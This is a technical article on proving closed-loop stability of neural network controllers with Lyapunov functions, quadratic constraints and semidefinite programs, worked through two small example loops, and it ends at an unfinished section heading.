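# Stability certificates for neural network controllers in feedback loops

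## What a stability certificate claims

A neural network controller reads the state of a physical system, such as the angle of a pendulum or the sideways offset of a car in its lane, and computes the next command for the motor or the steering. The command changes the state and the network reads the new state, so the network and the system form a feedback loop. The network can be trained by reinforcement learning or by imitating an existing controller, but good behaviour in training does not show that the loop will settle from every state it may meet later. A stability certificate is a mathematical proof that the loop settles. A computer usually finds the proof by solving a convex optimization problem, and the proof can then be verified by checking the signs of a few matrices.

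The word "stable" covers several different claims, and a proof of one is often no proof of another.

### The loop, its equilibrium and two small examples

The plant is the physical system under control, or its model. The simplest useful model is linear and moves in discrete time steps:

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k)

Here x(k) is the list of numbers that describes the state at step k, u(k) is the command, and A and B are fixed matrices. The controller is a feedforward network, u(k) = π(x(k)), with no memory. *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Yin, Seiler and Arcak, 2020) describes the network layer by layer. Each hidden layer multiplies the previous layer's output by a weight matrix, adds a bias vector and applies a scalar activation function to each entry. Typical activation functions are tanh and the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0,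 v). The output layer is linear.

An equilibrium is a state x\* where the loop stays once it arrives, so x\* = A x\* + B π(x\*). The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the loop converges to x\*. Shifting the coordinates so that x\* = 0 keeps the formulas short.

*Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems* (2018) gives the standard two-part definition. An equilibrium is stable if, for every tolerance ε, there is a distance δ such that a state starting within δ of the equilibrium stays within ε of it forever. It is asymptotically stable if, in addition, all trajectories that start close enough converge to it. Convergence alone is not enough because a trajectory could start close to the equilibrium and move far away before returning.

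Two loops with a single state variable are small enough to check by hand. Write x⁺ for the next state.

Loop A: x⁺ = 0.5x − 1.2 tanh(tanh x)

Loop B: x⁺ = 1.2x − tanh x

In Loop A, the plant would settle without a controller because 0.5x halves the state at every step. The network has two hidden layers of one neuron each and an output weight of −1.2. In Loop B, the plant is unstable. Without control, its state grows by 20 percent per step, and a network with one neuron has to counteract that growth.

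Loop A converges to 0 from any starting state, which follows from the slope of its right-hand side. The derivative of tanh(tanh x) is a product of two factors, each positive and at most 1. It equals 1 at x = 0 and tends to 0 as |x| grows. The slope of the whole map therefore lies between 0.5 − 1.2 = −0.7 and 0.5, so any two states x and y obey |x⁺ − y⁺| ≤ 0.7|x − y|. Setting y = 0 gives |x(k)| ≤ 0.7ᵏ|x(0)|. Starting from x = 100, the state is below 0.08 in magnitude after twenty steps. Because the slope is negative near 0, the state changes sign at each step there, but its magnitude still shrinks by at least 30 percent every step.

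Loop B's slope, 1.2 minus the derivative of tanh, lies between 0.2 and 1.2, so the map is increasing and a positive state stays positive. A positive state moves towards zero exactly when 1.2x − tanh x < x, that is, when 0.2x < tanh x. This holds up to x ≈ 4.9995, where the two sides are equal, and symmetry gives the same limit for negative x. Below the limit, the state falls at every step and converges to zero. The limit itself is a second, unstable equilibrium. Beyond it, the state grows without bound, because the plant's growth of 0.2x exceeds tanh x, which never exceeds 1. The region of attraction is therefore |x| < 4.9995, or about 5.

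### Why simulation cannot replace a proof

Monte Carlo simulation, an alternative to a certificate, runs the loop from many starting states. Yin and colleagues note that it can probe stability but gives no formal guarantee. In Loop B, a thousand random starts between −4 and 4 all converge, but these runs don't reveal what happens from 5.1. Short runs can also make a moving state look as if it is at rest. Ten steps from x = 5.001 end near 5.009, and ten steps from 4.999 end near 4.996, although the first state is heading to infinity and the second to zero. Covering the state space also takes many more runs as state variables are added. For a car model with four state variables, a grid of 100 values per axis needs 100 million runs and still leaves the states between grid points untested.

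No algorithm can take an arbitrary plant and network weights and always decide whether the closed loop is globally stable. Korda (2022), in *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks*, proved that the question is undecidable even for a linear plant with a ReLU network. The proof uses earlier work showing that stability is undecidable for systems of the form x⁺ = sat(Dx), where D is a matrix and sat clips each entry to the range from −1 to 1. Two ReLUs reproduce the clipping exactly, since sat(v) = ReLU(v + 1) − ReLU(v − 1) − 1, so an algorithm for ReLU loops would also decide the clipped systems.

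The result rules out a method that always finishes, never certifies a false claim and never misses a true one, though proofs for particular loops may still be possible. Certificate methods give up the last of these properties, so they are sound (they never certify a false claim) but conservative (they fail to certify some true ones). Korda stresses that if the computer finds no proof, we can conclude nothing about the loop.

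### From a falling function to a matrix inequality

Almost all certificates use a Lyapunov function, an idea of the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. This is a function V that is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and lower after every step, so V(x⁺) < V(x) for x ≠ 0. It works like an energy that the loop keeps losing. Korda gives a short argument that proves convergence without computing any trajectories, under the slightly stronger condition that V drops by at least ‖x‖² at each step. Since V is never negative, the total drop along a trajectory is at most the starting value V(x(0)), so the sum of all ‖x(k)‖² is also at most V(x(0)). An infinite sum of nonnegative terms can be finite only if the terms go to zero, so the state converges.

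A Lyapunov function describes a closed loop, with nothing coming in from outside. Treating the plant or the network as a separate part, with an input u and an output y, takes a more general notion, which Willems (1972), in *Dissipative dynamical systems part I*, introduced. A part is dissipative if it has a nonnegative storage function V of its state whose growth never exceeds a supply rate s, a stated function of input and output. In discrete time:

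V(x(k+1)) − V(x(k)) ≤ s(u(k), y(k))

van der Schaft (2017), in *Dissipative Systems Theory*, requires the inequality for all starting states and all allowed inputs, so it is a property of the part and not of one experiment. Without an input and with s = 0, as Willems and Takaba (2007), in *Dissipativity and stability of interconnections*, point out, it reduces to Lyapunov's condition that V does not grow.

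To let a computer search for V, we restrict it to a family with adjustable numbers, usually V(x) = xᵀPx with an unknown symmetric matrix P. The conditions on P then become a linear matrix inequality (LMI), which requires a symmetric matrix F₀ + p₁F₁ + … + pₘFₘ to be positive or negative definite, where the Fᵢ are known and the pᵢ are unknown. (A symmetric matrix M is positive definite, M ≻ 0, if zᵀMz > 0 for every nonzero z, and negative definite, M ≺ 0, if zᵀMz < 0 for every nonzero z.) For the linear loop x⁺ = Ax, V falls exactly when AᵀPA − P ≺ 0. LMIs are convenient because their solutions form a convex set, and algorithms can find a solution, or show that none exists, in polynomial time (Boyd, El Ghaoui and colleagues, 1994, *Linear Matrix Inequalities in System and Control Theory*). A semidefinite program (SDP) minimizes a linear function of the unknowns under LMI constraints.

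A neural network controller makes the feedback loop nonlinear. Let w collect the outputs of all the activation functions, and let z = (x, w). The next state is linear in z, so V(x⁺) − V(x) equals zᵀF(P)z for a matrix F(P) that depends linearly on P. P must make this expression negative for every z that the network can produce from a nonzero state. Those z form a curved surface, and no matrix test applies to it directly.

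Quadratic constraints supply a way around. Suppose each activation function obeys an inequality zᵀQᵢz ≥ 0 for every z on the surface; limits on the ratio or slope of the function give such inequalities. It is then enough to make zᵀF(P)z negative for all nonzero z that satisfy the inequalities, a larger set than the surface but a simpler one. Now look for nonnegative weights λᵢ, the multipliers, such that

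F(P) + λ₁Q₁ + … + λₘQₘ ≺ 0

If they exist, multiplying by zᵀ on the left and z on the right gives a negative total. Every term with a λᵢ is at least zero, so zᵀF(P)z must be negative, and V falls. Control theorists call this argument the S-procedure. The unknowns P and λᵢ enter linearly, so the condition is an LMI.

Loop B gives a case small enough to check on paper. For |x| ≤ 2, the value w = tanh x lies between 0.48x and x, so (w − 0.48x)(x − w) ≥ 0. Take V(x) = x² and the multiplier 1.6. Then

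(1.2x − w)² − x² + 1.6(w − 0.48x)(x − w) = −0.328x² − 0.032xw − 0.6w²

The right-hand side is negative for every pair (x, w) other than (0, 0), because the cross term is too small to outweigh the two squares. Hence x² falls whenever 0 < |x| ≤ 2, so a state that starts in [−2, 2] stays there and converges to zero. The only property of tanh that the proof uses is that it lies between the two lines, so the proof also covers every other activation function between them.

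The S-procedure can fail to find suitable multipliers even when V falls on the whole set that the constraints describe. Boyd and colleagues note that this cannot happen with a single quadratic constraint, provided some z satisfies it strictly. With several constraints there is no such guarantee, and a network normally contributes at least one constraint per neuron. A failed search can therefore have three causes besides an unstable loop: the constraints admit behaviour that the network does not have, no multipliers exist although V falls, or the loop's Lyapunov functions are not quadratic.

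Most of these methods are older than neural network control. As Boyd and colleagues recount, Lyapunov published the first such matrix inequality in about 1890, and in the 1940s Lur'e and Postnikov applied Lyapunov's method to a control loop with one nonlinearity in the actuator, solving the inequalities by hand. Pyatnitskii and Skorodinskii turned the problem with several nonlinearities into a convex program in 1982, and from 1988 Nesterov and Nemirovskii's interior-point methods made such programs fast to solve. Neural networks entered this field as models of dynamical systems. Nikolakopoulou, Hong and Braatz (2022), in *Dynamic state feedback controller and observer design for dynamic artificial neural network models*, trace these models from the recurrent networks of Hopfield in 1982 and of Michel, Farrell and Porod in 1989 to the neural state space models of Suykens, De Moor and Vandewalle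 in 1995. In 1998 Ríos-Patrón and Braatz represented such networks as a linear system in feedback with a set of simple scalar nonlinearities, which is nearly Lur'e's problem, and in 2018 they and Kim derived stability criteria from the activation functions' ratio and slope limits. Deep learning researchers began using quadratic constraints at about the same time. Hashemi, Ruths and Fazlyab (2020), in *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization*, list work on networks in isolation by Raghunathan and colleagues in 2018 and by Fazlyab and colleagues in 2019, followed by 2020 papers by Hu and colleagues and by Yin and colleagues on networks in a loop with the plant. They also list a 2021 paper by Pauli and colleagues that trains networks with a limit on their sensitivity.

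### Four claims that go by the name of stability

Global stability is the strongest claim. It means that the equilibrium is asymptotically stable and that every starting state leads to it. Loop A has this property. The proof needs constraints on the activation functions that hold for all inputs, and a plant model that is accurate at every distance from the equilibrium. Few physical models are, because motors have a maximum torque, for example, and a linearized pendulum model is poor when the pendulum is half a turn from the equilibrium. Loop B cannot be globally stable, nor can any other loop that combines a bounded controller with a linear plant whose matrix A has an eigenvalue of magnitude above 1. Far enough from the equilibrium, the plant's growth exceeds what the controller can counteract.

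For unstable plants, the realistic claim is stability within a stated region, a set of starting states that are all proven to converge. Yin and colleagues compute an ellipsoid, {x : (x − x\*)ᵀP(x − x\*) ≤ 1}, that lies inside the region of attraction. The activation constraints then have to hold only locally, so they can be much tighter. The certified set must be a level set of V that fits inside a box around the equilibrium where the constraints hold and V falls. The whole box can't be certified, because a trajectory can lower V and still step out of the box, where the constraints no longer hold. But the state cannot leave the level set as V falls, so the constraints remain valid at the next step and, by induction, at every later step. The user has to make sure that the loop starts inside the set and that no outside disturbance later pushes it out. The set may also be far smaller than the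 true region of attraction. The hand calculation for Loop B certified |x| ≤ 2, while the real limit is near 5.

Incremental convergence compares two trajectories with each other, whereas the first two claims compare one trajectory with an equilibrium. It holds if any two trajectories under the same external input approach each other, usually at a guaranteed rate. Loop A contracts in this sense, by a factor of 0.7 or better per step. This claim is useful when the exact equilibrium is unknown. Adding an unknown constant to the right-hand side of Loop A moves the equilibrium but doesn't affect the factor of 0.7, so the loop settles at the new equilibrium. The proof has to bound the slope of the activation functions between any two inputs, not just their ratio to the input at one point. In Loop B, the starting states 4 and 4.5 both lead to zero, but the distance between them grows from 0.50 to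 0.60 after one step, so plain distance does not contract across the region of attraction. A proof that uses incremental constraints does not necessarily establish incremental convergence. Hashemi and colleagues derive such constraints for a network, but their stability test fixes one of the two points at the equilibrium and therefore gives a regional claim of the second kind.

A bounded gain limits the effect of ongoing disturbances on a loop. Let d(k) be a disturbance added to the plant equation and e(k) the error of interest, such as the distance from the equilibrium. The claim is that, if the loop starts at rest, the sum of all |e(k)|² is at most γ² times the sum of all |d(k)|², for a known number γ. In dissipativity terms, the loop has the supply rate γ²|d|² − |e|². For linear systems, the bounded-real lemma, which Boyd and colleagues present for continuous time, turns the question into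 an LMI, and the test is exact under mild technical conditions. With a network in the loop, quadratic constraints again replace the activation functions, and the test becomes conservative. Loop A has a gain of at most 1/(1 − 0.7), or about 3.3. Loop B has no finite gain, although its equilibrium is asymptotically stable, because a single disturbance of size 6 moves the state from rest to 6, and it never returns. A gain bound for a loop with a limited region of attraction can therefore hold only for disturbances of limited size.

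These four proofs are about equations, and in the basic form given here they all assume that A and B are exact, that the network receives the true state without delay, and that the actuator applies the command u as computed.

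## Bounding the activation functions

The first step towards a certificate is to list the quadratic inequalities that the network's activation functions satisfy, which the S-procedure requires. The weights don't need such inequalities because they act linearly and the matrix inequality can contain them exactly, so we begin by separating them from the activation functions.

### Separating the weights from the activations

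Yin and colleagues give every activation function its own input and output signal. In layer i, the vector v⁽ⁱ⁾ collects the inputs to the activation functions and w⁽ⁱ⁾ = φ(v⁽ⁱ⁾) collects their outputs. A network with two hidden layers then obeys

v⁽¹⁾ = W⁽¹⁾x + b⁽¹⁾, v⁽²⁾ = W⁽²⁾w⁽¹⁾ + b⁽²⁾, u = W⁽³⁾w⁽²⁾ + b⁽³⁾

A single matrix N holds all three equations. Each row below lists the blocks that multiply x, w⁽¹⁾, w⁽²⁾ and the constant 1:

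| | x | w⁽¹⁾ | w⁽²⁾ | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 0 | 0 | W⁽³⁾ | b⁽³⁾ |
| v⁽¹⁾ | W⁽¹⁾ | 0 | 0 | b⁽¹⁾ |
| v⁽²⁾ | 0 | W⁽²⁾ | 0 | b⁽²⁾ |

The network is now the matrix N together with one scalar equation per neuron, wᵢ = φ(vᵢ), where i indexes the neurons across all layers. For Loop A, the matrix gives v₁ = x, v₂ = w₁ and u = −1.2w₂. This only changes the notation, and the approximation enters when we replace the scalar equations with inequalities.

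### Sector and slope inequalities

A function φ lies in the sector [α, β] if its graph lies between the lines αv and βv through the origin:

(φ(v) − αv)(βv − φ(v)) ≥ 0 for every v

Since tanh 0 = 0 and the derivative of tanh lies between 0 and 1, w = tanh v lies between 0 and v. Its sector is therefore [0, 1], and the sector inequality becomes w(v − w) ≥ 0. Both factors are nonnegative for positive v and nonpositive for negative v, so the same inequality covers both signs of v. A ReLU returns either 0 or v, so it lies in the same sector, with w(v − w) exactly zero.

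A slope restriction compares the outputs at two inputs v and v′. Write Δv = v − v′ and Δw = φ(v) − φ(v′). The ratio Δw/Δv must lie between α and β, which Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, turn into a quadratic inequality by multiplying through by (Δv)²:

(Δw − αΔv)(βΔv − Δw) ≥ 0

For tanh, the ratio equals the derivative at some point between v′ and v, so it lies between 0 and 1. For a ReLU, it is 1 if both inputs are positive, 0 if both are negative, and between 0 and 1 if their signs differ. Both functions therefore have slopes in [0, 1].

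If φ(0) = 0, setting v′ = 0 in the slope inequality gives the sector inequality. The sector inequality does not imply the slope inequality, because v sin²v lies in the sector [0, 1] but has unbounded slope.

*Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (2024) names three activations that are not slope-restricted: MaxMin, GroupSort and Householder. They are exceptions to Fazlyab and colleagues' statement that all activation functions used in deep learning are slope-restricted. MaxMin, for example, takes a pair of inputs and returns the larger one first. Each output depends on both inputs, so the ratio of one output to one input has no fixed limits, and networks that use these activations need their own constraints.

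To combine the neurons, we give each one a nonnegative multiplier λᵢ and add:

λ₁(w₁ − α₁v₁)(β₁v₁ − w₁) + … + λₙ(wₙ − αₙvₙ)(βₙvₙ − wₙ) ≥ 0

The sum is nonnegative because each term is. In matrix notation, the multipliers form a diagonal matrix because each term involves only one neuron. Replacing each vᵢ with the expression given by its row of N leaves a quadratic inequality in x and w alone that is linear in the λᵢ, as the S-procedure requires. For Loop A with global sectors, this inequality is λ₁w₁(x − w₁) + λ₂w₂(w₁ − w₂) ≥ 0.

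### Local sectors from intervals

The sector [0, 1] cannot be used to certify Loop B because it contains the function w = 0, which gives x⁺ = 1.2x, a loop with no Lyapunov function. But the ratio tanh(v)/v is close to zero only when |v| is large. On an interval [−r, r], the ratio is smallest at the two ends, so tanh lies in the narrower sector [tanh(r)/r, 1].

The lower slope is tanh(1)/1 ≈ 0.762 for r = 1 and tanh(3)/3 ≈ 0.332 for r = 3. In Loop B, w = kx gives x⁺ = (1.2 − k)x, so each step shrinks the state to between 0.20 and 0.44 of its size for r = 1, and to between 0.20 and 0.87 for r = 3. A wider interval covers more starting states, but the guaranteed convergence is slower. The guarantee disappears when tanh(r)/r falls to 0.2, at r ≈ 4.9995, which is the true edge of the region of attraction. We should not expect such an exact match with more neurons or state variables.

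In a deeper network, the later layers need intervals too. Yin and colleagues choose an interval for each input of the first layer and compute the rest by interval arithmetic. Because tanh is increasing, an input between l and h gives an output between tanh l and tanh h. Each entry of v⁽²⁾ is y₁w₁ + … + yₘwₘ + b, where the yⱼ come from one row of W⁽²⁾. If each wⱼ lies within ρⱼ of a midpoint cⱼ, that entry lies within |y₁|ρ₁ + … + |yₘ|ρₘ of y₁c₁ + … + yₘcₘ + b. The same two steps give the intervals for each later layer.

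The calculation for Loop A is short because its hidden weights are 1. The table gives the lower limits on the ratio w/v, for a sector constraint, and on the derivative, for a slope constraint:

| Range of x | Neuron 1, ratio | Neuron 1, slope | Neuron 2, ratio | Neuron 2, slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | 0.762 | 0.420 | 0.843 | 0.588 |
| [−3, 3] | 0.332 | 0.010 | 0.763 | 0.423 |
| all x | 0 | 0 | 0.762 | 0.420 |

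The second neuron has a useful bound even when x is unlimited, because the output of the first tanh stays between −1 and 1. For the first neuron with unlimited x, both limits are 0. Everywhere else in the table, the slope limit is lower than the ratio limit, so a proof of incremental convergence, which needs slope constraints, relies on looser constraints.

Interval arithmetic discards the dependence between signals. If two neurons both compute tanh x and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the true result is zero, but for |x| ≤ 1 the computed interval is [−1.52, 1.52]. Such errors can grow from layer to layer. Hashemi and colleagues adapt a method from Zhang and colleagues (2018) that bounds each activation function between two sloping lines instead of two constants. Their algorithm still passes only an interval from one layer to the next, so it also misses this cancellation.

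Intervals alone would not prove convergence. In *Ensuring Both Positivity and Stability Using Sector-Bounded Nonlinearity*, Montazeri Hedesh and Siami (2024) point out that interval propagation gives a set of possible outputs with no explicit link to the input. A sector bound provides that link because it forces the output w to shrink to zero as the input v does.

For a ReLU, an interval that extends to both sides of zero gives the sector [0, 1] however short it is, so narrowing the interval helps only if it stops containing both signs. If all inputs in the interval are positive, w = v, and if all are negative, w = 0. Hashemi and colleagues use these facts as equalities, which can take multipliers of either sign.

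A narrow first interval gives tight sectors but limits the certified region, so Yin and colleagues suggest trying a grid of widths and keeping the one that yields the largest region. In their pendulum example, they restrict every first-layer input to within ±0.1, where tanh v lies between 0.997v and v. The certificate must also include a proof, using the Lyapunov function, that the state never leaves the region where these limits hold.

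### Sectors around a nonzero equilibrium

If the network has biases, the inputs to its activation functions are usually nonzero at the equilibrium. Suppose a tanh neuron has equilibrium input v\* = 1 and output w\* ≈ 0.762. A sector [0, 1] through the origin permits any output from 0 to 1 at that input. The state can then leave the equilibrium without violating the constraints, so no Lyapunov function can prove the equilibrium stable under these constraints.

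An offset sector passes its two lines through (v\*, w\*) instead of the origin:

(w − w\* − α(v − v\*))(β(v − v\*) − (w − w\*)) ≥ 0

For inputs between 0 and 2, the line from the equilibrium point to the right end of the curve has slope (0.964 − 0.762)/1 ≈ 0.202, and the line to the left end has slope 0.762. The curve bends downwards on this interval, so the lines from the equilibrium point to all other points on the curve have slopes between these two values, and the sector is [0.202, 0.762]. Subtracting the equilibrium equations from the network equations also removes the biases from N.

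However, we must first compute the equilibrium and pass it through the network to find every v\* and w\*. A slope inequality avoids this step because it holds for all pairs of inputs, including those with v′ = v\*, whatever v\* is.

### Richer constraints and their cost

With one sector inequality per neuron, the ratio w/v can take any value in its sector, independently at every neuron and every time step. The ratios in a real network are much more restricted. Richer constraints capture some of these restrictions but require more computation.

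The off-by-one constraint links successive time steps. It is an integral quadratic constraint (IQC), an inequality that holds for a sum over time but not necessarily at each step. For tanh, let p(k) = v(k) − w(k), with p(−1) = 0. Then for every final step K,

w(0)[p(0) − p(−1)] + … + w(K)[p(K) − p(K−1)] ≥ 0

Both w and p increase with v, so w plotted against p is an increasing curve. Each term is at least the signed area under that curve between p(k−1) and p(k). These areas add up to the signed area between 0 and p(K), which is never negative, so the sum of the terms is never negative either. For example, if the input to a neuron is 2 and then 1, the terms are 0.999 and −0.607, which add up to 0.392.

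Using this inequality requires storing p(k−1) for every neuron, which adds one filter state per neuron to the Lyapunov function. With a two-state plant and 64 neurons, the size of Yin and colleagues' pendulum example, the matrix P grows from 2 × 2 to 66 × 66, and the number of unknowns in it from 3 to 2,211. They used only local sectors for the activation functions in that example.

The off-by-one constraint belongs to a larger family, the Zames–Falb multipliers, which can also link more distant steps. A static version links different neurons at the same step and needs no filter states. It has the form wᵀQ(v − w) ≥ 0, where Q has no positive entries off the diagonal and no negative row or column sums. With two neurons, one such inequality is

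(w₁ − w₂)[(v₁ − v₂) − (w₁ − w₂)] ≥ 0

This is the slope inequality with the two neurons' inputs in place of v and v′. It holds only if both neurons apply the same function.

ReLUs satisfy still more constraints. A ReLU's output w is never negative and never less than its input v, so w ≥ 0 and w − v ≥ 0. The product of any two such quantities, from the same neuron or from different ones, is therefore nonnegative, which gives a valid quadratic constraint. The equality w(v − w) = 0 gives another, whose multiplier can have either sign. Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations*, derived every quadratic constraint that a layer of ReLUs satisfies. They fix a pattern of signs for the n inputs, which makes each output a known linear function of the input magnitudes. A proposed constraint then becomes a quadratic form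 that must be nonnegative for all nonnegative magnitudes, meaning that its matrix must be copositive. This gives one condition for each of the 2ⁿ sign patterns. Only two functions satisfy the complete set, the ReLU layer φ(v) and its mirror image −φ(−v), which satisfies exactly the same quadratic constraints.

In their test, a scale factor sets how strongly four ReLUs act on a linear system. With the sign products and the equality, the solver stops finding a stability proof at a factor of 0.699. With the complete set, it finds one up to about 1.10. Adding static Zames–Falb multipliers to the smaller set does not improve the result, and Vahedi Noori and colleagues prove that it never can for ReLUs. Computing twenty points took 17.5 seconds with the smaller set and 22.1 with the complete one, but the difference is small only because there are four neurons. The complete set needs 1,024 conditions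 for ten neurons and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for 64. Checking whether even one matrix is copositive is hard in general, so the solver uses a stricter condition, which is equivalent to copositivity only up to four neurons.

### An invalid multiplier

Links between neurons are easy to get wrong. Fazlyab and colleagues introduced LipSDP, a semidefinite program that bounds how much a network's output can change per unit change of its input. Its densest variant, LipSDP-Network, gives a multiplier to every pair of neurons. For slopes in [0, 1], the constraint on neurons i and j is

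(Δvᵢ − Δvⱼ)(Δwᵢ − Δwⱼ) − (Δwᵢ − Δwⱼ)² ≥ 0

where Δ now means the change in a neuron's signal between two inputs to the network. Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, showed that this inequality is false. Take two ReLUs. The input to the first rises from −1.5 to 0, so its output stays at 0. The input to the second rises from 0 to 1, and so does its output. The left-hand side is then 0.5 × (−1) − 1 = −1.5. (The matrix form in the paper doubles this to −3. The paper prints −2, but only the sign matters.)

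The mistake is in the proof by Fazlyab and colleagues. They first correctly prove the pair inequality for a single function with φ(0) = 0, applied at both neurons. They then apply it to the shifted functions φ(vᵢ + δ) − φ(vᵢ), which describe changes from a starting input and differ between neurons whenever the neurons start from different inputs. For example, if one tanh neuron starts on the steep part of its curve and another on the flat part, the same change of input moves their outputs by very different amounts. A stability proof that combines offset sectors with pair constraints could contain the same mistake, because the shift to the equilibrium also makes the neurons' functions differ.

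Pauli and colleagues also give a small network for which the false constraint leads to an absurd bound:

f(x) = tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 0.5

The function f resembles a cosine between −π/2 and π/2, and its slope at x = 1 is about −0.93. When x changes, the inputs to both neurons change by the same amount, so Δv₁ − Δv₂ = 0 and the pair constraint reduces to −(Δw₁ − Δw₂)² ≥ 0. This holds only if the two outputs change equally, which would make f constant because f depends on their difference. LipSDP-Network therefore accepts any positive number, however small, as a bound on the slope. With only diagonal multipliers, both equal to 1, the same program gives a bound of 1, which is correct and close to the true value.

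The remedy is to keep the multipliers diagonal. Xu and Sivaranjani (2024), in *ECLipsE*, cite a counterexample and use only variants with one multiplier per neuron or per layer. *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (2026) also states the slope constraint for diagonal multipliers. However, *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) still describes LipSDP as permitting a dense multiplier matrix, which it narrows to a band around the diagonal. Any band wider than the diagonal can still link neurons, so bounds from it need to be checked against the counterexample.

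Some constraints linking neurons also hold for changes. Vahedi Noori and colleagues prove that (Δv₁ − Δv₂)² + 2Δw₁Δw₂ ≥ 0 for ReLUs, and derive the complete set of constraints on changes, which has 4ⁿ conditions. On a network with three hidden neurons, the complete set lowers the Lipschitz bound from 1.2528 to 1.1817. The largest ratio of output change to input change observed over ten million random pairs of inputs was also 1.1817, so the bound appears tight for this network.

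A loose constraint and an invalid one have opposite effects on a certificate, as Loop B shows. The sector [0, 1] is valid for all x but too loose, and the search fails. The sector [0.33, 1] is valid for |x| ≤ 3. With V(x) = x² and the multiplier 1.7, it gives

(1.2x − w)² − x² + 1.7(w − 0.33x)(x − w) = −0.121x² − 0.139xw − 0.7w²

The right-hand side is negative except at (0, 0), so every state in [−3, 3] converges. The same sector does not hold for all x. At x = 6 it requires w to be at least 1.98, but tanh 6 is about 1. Assuming the sector for all x would leave the algebra unchanged and would seem to prove that Loop B converges from every state, but from x = 6 the next state is 6.2, and the loop diverges.

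The S-procedure proves that V falls at every point that satisfies the constraints. Loose constraints admit points that the network can never produce. V must fall at those points too, which makes a proof harder to find, but any proof found is still valid. An invalid constraint excludes points that the network does produce. V may rise at those points even when the matrix inequality holds, so checking the signs of the final matrices cannot reveal the error.

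Each constraint should also be tested on many random inputs, which takes little computation. A single negative value, like the −1.5 above, disproves the constraint, but the test can't prove that it always holds. Computed lower slopes must be rounded down and upper slopes rounded up, so a lower slope of 0.3317 becomes 0.33.

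## Certifying the whole loop with one semidefinite program

Yin and colleagues combine the network matrix N, the sector inequalities and the plant in a theorem with two kinds of matrix inequality. The first makes the Lyapunov function decrease wherever the sector bounds hold. The second keeps the certified states inside the region where those bounds hold. A computer solves both together as one semidefinite program, and a solution certifies the whole loop because the program includes the plant and every neuron.

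### The two conditions

For each neuron in the first layer, choose a half-width rᵢ and assume that its input stays within rᵢ of its equilibrium value vᵢ\*. Interval arithmetic then gives every neuron an offset sector [αᵢ, βᵢ], as in the previous section.

Let Δ denote deviation from equilibrium, and let z = (Δx, Δw) collect the deviations of the state and of all neuron outputs. The deviation of the next state is Gz, where G has A in the columns for the state, B times the output weights in the columns for the last hidden layer, and zeros elsewhere. In Loop A, for example, G = (0.5, 0, −1.2). The matrix E picks out the state deviation from z, so Δx = Ez.

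The decrease condition asks for a positive definite P and nonnegative multipliers λᵢ with

GᵀPG − EᵀPE + λ₁Q₁ + … + λₙQₙ ≺ 0

Here zᵀQᵢz = (Δwᵢ − αᵢΔvᵢ)(βᵢΔvᵢ − Δwᵢ) is the sector inequality of neuron i, with Δvᵢ written in terms of z. The first two terms give V(x⁺) − V(x) for V(x) = ΔxᵀPΔx.

The containment condition has one small matrix per neuron in the first layer. With Wᵢ for row i of the first weight matrix and a semicolon between the rows of blocks, it reads

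[rᵢ², Wᵢ; Wᵢᵀ, P] ⪰ 0

where M ⪰ 0 means zᵀMz ≥ 0 for every z. If P and the multipliers satisfy both conditions, the equilibrium is asymptotically stable, and every state in the ellipsoid ΔxᵀPΔx ≤ 1 converges to it.

Many matrices P may qualify, and the user wants one with a large ellipsoid. Each eigenvalue of P equals one divided by the square of a semi-axis, so Yin and colleagues minimize the trace of P, which is the sum of its eigenvalues. The trace is linear in P, so a semidefinite program can minimize it. The trace also depends on the units of the state, so measuring an angle in degrees instead of radians changes which ellipsoid is chosen.

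### Why the argument is not circular

The proof goes one time step at a time to avoid circular reasoning. The sector bounds hold only if the state stays in a certain region, and the proof that it stays there uses the sector bounds.

Suppose that x(k) lies in the ellipsoid. For P ≻ 0, a standard identity, the Schur complement, turns the containment condition into WᵢP⁻¹Wᵢᵀ ≤ rᵢ². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

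(WᵢΔx)² ≤ (WᵢP⁻¹Wᵢᵀ)(ΔxᵀPΔx) ≤ rᵢ² · 1

Since WᵢΔx is the deviation of the input to neuron i in the first layer, every first-layer input lies in its assumed interval at step k. Interval arithmetic guarantees the same for the later layers, so all the sector inequalities hold at step k.

Now multiply the decrease condition by zᵀ on the left and z on the right. Because the inequality is strict, some ε > 0 exists with

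V(x(k+1)) − V(x(k)) + (weighted sum of sector terms) ≤ −ε‖Δx(k)‖²

The sector terms are nonnegative at step k, so removing them leaves V(x(k+1)) ≤ V(x(k)) − ε‖Δx(k)‖² ≤ 1. The next state is therefore in the ellipsoid too, and we can repeat the argument from there. We use the sectors at step k+1 only after showing that x(k+1) is in the ellipsoid, so the only assumption about the trajectory is that x(0) is in the ellipsoid. Every trajectory that starts in the ellipsoid therefore stays in it, which means the ellipsoid is forward invariant. Convergence then follows as in the first section.

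Loop B shows why both conditions are necessary. For r = 2, its containment matrix is [4, 1; 1, P], which requires P ≥ 1/4. The earlier hand proof used V = x² and the multiplier 1.6. Dividing both by four gives P = 0.25 and a multiplier of 0.4, which certify the set [−2, 2]. The decrease condition still holds if we multiply P and all the multipliers by any positive number, so it determines the ellipsoid's shape but not its size. Without the containment condition, P = 0.01 with the multiplier 0.016 would "certify" [−10, 10], although the loop diverges when it starts at 6.

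With a single state and a single neuron, the method loses almost nothing. For r = 4.9, the lower slope tanh(4.9)/4.9, rounded down, is 0.204. With V = x² and the multiplier 2.4, the decrease condition becomes

(1.2x − w)² − x² + 2.4(w − 0.204x)(x − w) = −0.0496x² + 0.4896xw − 1.4w²

This is negative except at (0, 0), since 4 × 0.0496 × 1.4 ≈ 0.278 exceeds 0.4896² ≈ 0.240. Scaling P to 1/4.9² makes the certified set [−4.9, 4.9], and the true limit is 4.9995.

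### A global certificate for Loop A

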